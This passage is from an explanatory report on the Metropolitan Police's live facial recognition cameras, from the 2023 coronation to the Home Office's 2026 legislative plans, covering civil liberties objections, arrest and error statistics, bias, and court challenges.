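The Home Affairs Committee's *Protests causing unsustainable pressure on policing resources* (February 2024) concluded that police had "generally maintained" the balance between protest and other people's rights at the coronation and at later marches over Gaza, although individual incidents had tested it. The MPs thought it was too early to judge whether the new powers worked and asked for a formal review of the Act. They assessed policing as a whole and did not settle whether the Republic arrests were lawful.

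Wagner had predicted "some fairly swift settlements". Free Malaysia Today's *UK anti-monarchy group head to sue police over coronation arrest* (2023) reported that Smith had applied for judicial review, in which a court examines whether a public body acted lawfully, and that the Met confirmed in September 2023 that it had received the claim. In early 2024 the Met said that the case was continuing without a settlement and had cost it £3,880 in fees for outside barristers. No later ruling or settlement in Smith's case appears to be public. The Met was also investigating a complaint about Chambers's arrest in May 2023, but no outcome appears to be public, and neither does any settlement with the Night Stars volunteers.

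The nine women from Haggerston are suing the Met for unlawful arrest, false imprisonment, assault and battery. Police held them for up to 14 hours and kept their phones for months. The Met denies wrongdoing. The claim had reached the High Court by August 2026, according to IBTimes UK's *Nine Women Arrested for Allegedly Planning To Disrupt King Charles' Coronation* (2026). If the claim goes to trial, the Met will have to justify the arrests, and some of the intelligence it has refused to publish may become public.

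## What did civil liberties groups object to, and how have their objections fared?

Civil liberties groups objected to the coronation cameras before the Met switched them on, so most of their arguments don't depend on what the cameras found that day or whether they played any part in the Republic arrests. Since 2023, the complaint about accuracy has become much weaker, while the warnings about protest have held up better.

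### Checking people whom nobody suspects

On 3 May 2023, Big Brother Watch (2023) said that LFR "turns the public into walking ID cards". Madeleine Stone, the group's legal and policy officer, objected to police treating hundreds of thousands of innocent spectators like suspects in a line-up, and called on the Home Secretary to ban the technology. Police officers usually have a reason to be interested in someone before they stop them, but LFR checks everybody and police have a reason only if a face matches.

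The Met replies that it keeps nothing on people who don't match. Chiswick told the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, "We do not collect data on a live facial recognition deployment," saying that the system compares each face in an instant and then permanently deletes it. This answers the worry that police are building a database of faces, but Big Brother Watch objected to the check itself, which happens before anything is deleted. In the Bridges case, the Court of Appeal treated the scan as an interference with private life even though South Wales Police also deleted face templates at once.

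Chiswick also said that people could avoid the cameras and that she had seen many turn around. Dawn Butler raised the case of someone who was fined £90 after covering their face near an LFR deployment. Chiswick answered that the Met put up signs, but she did not address the fine. At the coronation, turning back could also mean missing the procession.

The Met now also uses the cameras to check on some people who are not wanted. At the 2025 Notting Hill Carnival, officers stopped 30 registered sex offenders and found three in breach of their conditions, according to the Metropolitan Police. The Home Office's *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology* (2026) reports that they stopped 86 at the 2026 carnival and arrested seven. None of the other 106 was arrested for a breach. The Met defends these checks by citing cases such as a man in Lewisham whom a court had forbidden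 to hide his internet history. The cameras identified him in July 2025, officers found that he had a private browsing app, and he went to prison for 20 months.

These checks partly explain why many correct alerts don't end in an arrest. In the year to September 2025, the Met's cameras raised more than 2,000 correct alerts, which led to 962 arrests.

Big Brother Watch's *Facial recognition fight support the appeal* reports that 4.2 million faces were scanned in 2025, more than 60 times the coronation's total. In November 2026 the Met began a trial in which 100 officers carry handheld facial recognition devices. Big Brother Watch (2026) criticised the trial for scanning people without their consent. With these devices an officer chooses whom to photograph, so the objection to scanning a whole crowd doesn't apply, but the person photographed has less chance to walk away.

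### Deterring protest

Emmanuelle Andrews of Liberty, a British human rights organisation, told Byline Times that the use of LFR at the coronation was "extremely worrying". She warned that using it to target protesters would make it harder for people to stand up for what they believed in. Anna Bacciarelli of the international group Human Rights Watch said it could deter people from exercising their rights to expression and assembly. The Met does not publish the names on its watchlists, so people who have been arrested at a protest before can't be sure whether they are listed, and may be deterred even if they are not.

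Neither woman offered evidence that the coronation cameras had kept any protester at home. But the Met can't easily dismiss the possibility, because it named deterrence as a benefit of the deployment. If publicity about the cameras kept wanted people away, it may have kept some protesters away too.

At the time of the coronation, the Met said LFR was "not used to identify people" linked to protest. By November 2023 its wording was narrower. A spokesman told Byline Times that "to date, overt LFR has not been deployed for this purpose", and that the tactic was available if the force had intelligence about people with a criminal past attending. Instead of describing what the technology was for, the new statement covered only the Met's overt use so far and left open its future use for this purpose.

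The Met did not take up that option for another two and a half years. In September 2025 it did not use LFR at Unite the Kingdom, a rally led by the far-right activist Tommy Robinson, though it had used it at the Notting Hill Carnival weeks earlier. Sir Mark Rowley, the Met's commissioner, denied that this was a double standard and said the force had not used LFR at any London protest, according to Jaffer's *Met Police boss explains decision to not use facial recognition*.

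Unite the Kingdom marched again on 16 May 2026, and this time the Met used LFR cameras, calling it the first time the technology had been part of a protest policing operation. According to the Metropolitan Police's *4,000 officers prepare for day of protest in central London* (2026), the cameras would be in the borough of Camden, in an area that people going to the march were likely to use, but not on the route or at the assembly or rally points. Deputy Assistant Commissioner James Harman said the force had intelligence of a likely threat to public safety from some who might attend. The plan included no LFR cameras for the pro-Palestinian Nakba Day march from Kensington to Waterloo Place on the same day. Harman described past offences at both groups' protests, but cited such intelligence only for Unite the Kingdom.

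The Star reported that the Met later described the camera locations as "approach points to the march". Keeping the cameras off the route makes little difference to a protester who has to walk past them to get there. Big Brother Watch (2026) called the deployment "a frightening escalation" and argued that police could already detain anyone who used violence at a protest.

The 2026 deployment was the Met's first use of LFR at a protest only if the coronation doesn't count as one. Republic was protesting in Trafalgar Square that day, and some of its supporters may well have walked past an LFR van. But the Met deployed the cameras in 2023 for a royal event, and in 2026 because of who might join a march. The reason it gave in 2026 was public safety, not the marchers' politics. Even so, Liberty's warning proved more accurate than the Met's assurance.

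### How many scans is an arrest worth?

Stone predicted that the coronation cameras would probably bring no policing benefit and that the public would lose privacy. Bacciarelli called the Met's scanning in 2023 disproportionate. Charles Walker, a Conservative MP, was among 65 parliamentarians who wanted police to stop using live facial recognition immediately.

Chiswick told the committee that LFR is "not a tool for mass arrests" and compared what it does to finding a needle in a haystack. Her examples of people arrested included suspects in cases of grievous bodily harm and assaults on emergency workers, and an escaped prisoner. She said these people would still be at large without the technology.

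The cameras have since become much more productive:

| Deployment | Faces scanned | Arrests | Faces per arrest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coronation, May 2023 | 68,000 | 1 or 2 | 34,000 to 68,000 |
| 13 deployments in 2023, including the coronation | 247,764 | 12 | about 20,600 |
| All deployments, September 2024 to September 2025 | over 3 million | 962 | about 3,100 |
| Fixed cameras in Croydon, October 2025 to March 2026 | over 470,000 | 173 | about 2,700 |

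SC Media's *London police to expand live facial recognition use* (2026) describes the south London trial that produced the Croydon figures. Longer watchlists and a focus on crime hotspots probably explain much of the improvement. The coronation therefore looks like an unusually poor use of the technology, and campaigners who quote its results as typical are out of date.

Still, the Met scans about 3,000 people for each arrest. Whether that is too many depends on whether a scan that leaves no record does almost no harm to a passer-by or amounts to a police identity check, and statistics can't settle that. In the Bridges case, the Court of Appeal leaned towards the view that the harm is slight.

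It's also hard to know how many of these people police would have caught anyway. The Met's best evidence is individual cases, such as a man it arrested at the 2025 carnival who had been wanted by the courts for nearly ten years. The force says that more than 1,000 of its first 1,400 or so LFR arrests ended in a charge or caution. The evidence that the cameras reduce crime is weaker. According to the Home Office, the Met recorded 10.5% less crime in the Croydon area than a year earlier, but the announcement includes no comparison with similar areas without cameras.

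### Errors and bias

Stone also said that 86% of the Met's facial recognition alerts were inaccurate, which matches Big Brother Watch's count for the deployments before the coronation. Most of those errors had happened years earlier, and her prediction that police would wrongly flag many people at the coronation did not come true.

Three weeks later Butler asked Chiswick whether 81% of the people LFR had flagged were innocent. "I don't recognise those figures," Chiswick replied, and pointed to the coronation's two correct matches. Butler asked how many false matches there had been, and Chiswick said zero. Butler then said that police at a deployment near Oxford Circus in January 2022 had wrongly stopped someone and continued biometric checks after the person had shown identification. Chiswick did not have the details, but said the six most recent deployments had produced no false alerts.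 Butler suggested that this depended on how one measured them.

Butler and Chiswick were both talking about the share of alerts that were wrong, but over different periods. Butler's figure only makes sense as a description of the system's earlier record, while Chiswick was describing a few months of 2023, which had too few alerts to prove much.

There have now been enough alerts to judge the system's accuracy. In the year to September 2025, 0.5% of alerts were false, compared with Butler's figure of 81%. The Metropolitan Police says officers did not stop four of the ten people falsely matched that year, spoke to the other six for less than five minutes each and arrested none of them. Even if the Met counted some doubtful matches as correct, the old criticism would apply again only if it had misclassified hundreds of alerts.

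Errors can be serious even when they are rare. On 23 February 2024, cameras near London Bridge matched Shaun Thompson, a Black community worker, to a picture of his brother, who was on the watchlist. Officers questioned him and threatened to arrest him when he refused to give fingerprints. Big Brother Watch says that they held him for more than 20 minutes although he had shown them several identity documents, and that the Met later paid him a settlement. The officers made the software's mistake worse, although the Met presents officers' judgement as a safeguard against such mistakes. A stricter threshold might not have helped much, since brothers often look alike.

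The evidence on bias is less reassuring than the evidence on accuracy. Eight of those ten false alerts involved Black people, which warrants further investigation even though the sample is small. Butler also raised an objection that doesn't depend on errors, telling Chiswick that stop and search already discriminated against young Black men and that a system built on top of it would make this worse. Chiswick answered that the Met would never target a demographic group. But the watchlists now come mainly from custody photographs, so if police arrest one group more readily than another, more of that group's faces can end up on the lists, and even perfectly accurate cameras will reproduce that imbalance. The government promised in November 2026 that police technology would have to undergo independent tests for bias by age, gender and race, but tests of the software won't reveal who is on the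 lists.

### No Act of Parliament

Stone's final complaint was that LFR "is not referenced in a single UK law". The Met relied mainly on its common law powers.

In a post eleven days after the coronation, the Biometrics and Surveillance Camera Commissioner, who oversaw police use of such systems, took a position between the two. The commissioner thought it was too late for a ban and that "banning its use in every case is inviting operational disaster", and wrote that some victims and their families would not forgive the authorities for turning down a legitimate tool. But the commissioner also called oversight "incomplete, inconsistent and incoherent". The Surveillance Camera Code was the only legal instrument that dealt directly with police use of LFR, and a bill then before Parliament would have scrapped it without a replacement. The commissioner wanted Parliament to agree on principles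 flexible enough to cover later technologies, rather than a rigid statute. Chiswick also thought oversight was too complicated, though she wanted fewer bodies asking better questions.

The Code remained in place, but Parliament still had not passed a law on LFR, so Thompson and Silkie Carlo of Big Brother Watch went to court to challenge the policy that the Met had adopted in September 2024. They argued that it left officers too much choice over where to use the cameras and whom to look for. Two High Court judges unanimously dismissed the claim on 21 April 2026 in *The King (Shaun Thompson and Silkie Carlo) v The Commissioner of Police* (2026).

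The policy allows LFR in three situations: at hotspots for crime or missing persons, in protective security operations such as major events, and where specific intelligence suggests a wanted person will be present. It sets criteria for watchlists, requires senior approval and makes officers consider whether a deployment could put people off lawful protest. The judges held that these rules together were clear enough to prevent arbitrary decisions and corrected the faults the Court of Appeal had found in South Wales.

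The court considered only the 2024 policy, so it did not decide whether the coronation deployment, or facial recognition in general, was lawful. The claimants accepted that police had the power to use LFR. They did not argue that the policy was disproportionate, challenge the use of cameras at major events as such, or bring a claim under the equality duty. Page (2026), in *The legality of police live facial recognition policy*, argues that this narrow framing left significant questions unanswered.

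The campaigners won some changes before they lost the case. According to Big Brother Watch, the Met reviewed its earlier policy after the case began, and accepted that parts of it were not "clearly expressed" and could seem permissive. The new policy no longer allows officers to put people on a watchlist merely as victims or as associates of someone else on it. After the judgment, Thompson was seeking to appeal and Big Brother Watch was raising money for the case. No decision on an appeal appears to be public.

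### The promised law and the fixed cameras

By then the government had accepted that it should legislate. Computer Weekly reported that the Home Office had called the existing rules "complicated and difficult to understand". The Home Office consulted on a new law from December 2025 to February 2026. In its response, *New legal framework for law enforcement use of biometrics*, Liberty asks for a short list of permitted purposes in legislation and for someone independent to authorise the most intrusive uses.

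In July 2026 Lord Foster, chair of the Lords Justice and Home Affairs Committee, asked the Home Secretary, Shabana Mahmood, why legislation on facial recognition was taking so long and why she had allowed fixed cameras in the meantime. Biometric Update's *UK Home Secretary pressed over delays to facial recognition legislation* (2026) reports that Mahmood thought facial recognition already had a legal basis but needed a more robust one if all 43 police forces in England and Wales were to use it consistently.

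The Home Office published its plans on 4 November 2026. A new watchdog would monitor the police and could ask a court to bar a force that broke the rules from using the technology. A statutory code would set standards. The law would require police to act on intelligence and in proportion, and to use facial recognition only when officers believe that wanted people could be in the area. That last test may rule out few deployments, because wanted people could be in almost any busy part of London. It also leaves the decision to officers, whereas Liberty wanted an independent check.

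William Webster, the current Biometrics and Surveillance Camera Commissioner, welcomed the plans in *Commissioner's statement on facial recognition consultation response* (2026), but said they lacked detail on how to measure necessity and proportionality and on whether the watchdog would have enough money. As of 17 November, the government had not introduced the Police Reform Bill, which is to contain the new law, in Parliament.

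The Met is expanding its use of cameras before the law is in place. In June 2026 it announced that it would attach dozens of them to street furniture in central London by the end of the year and monitor them remotely. Foot (2026), in *Liberty slams Met on facial recognition*, reports that they will scan hundreds of thousands of faces a day, several times the coronation's total. Akiko Hart, Liberty's director, said the Met should pause its use of the technology until the law was in place. As of October, fixed cameras on Oxford Street were due to start scanning Christmas shoppers in December, according to Crow's Nest's *Met Police deploys live facial recognition* (2026).
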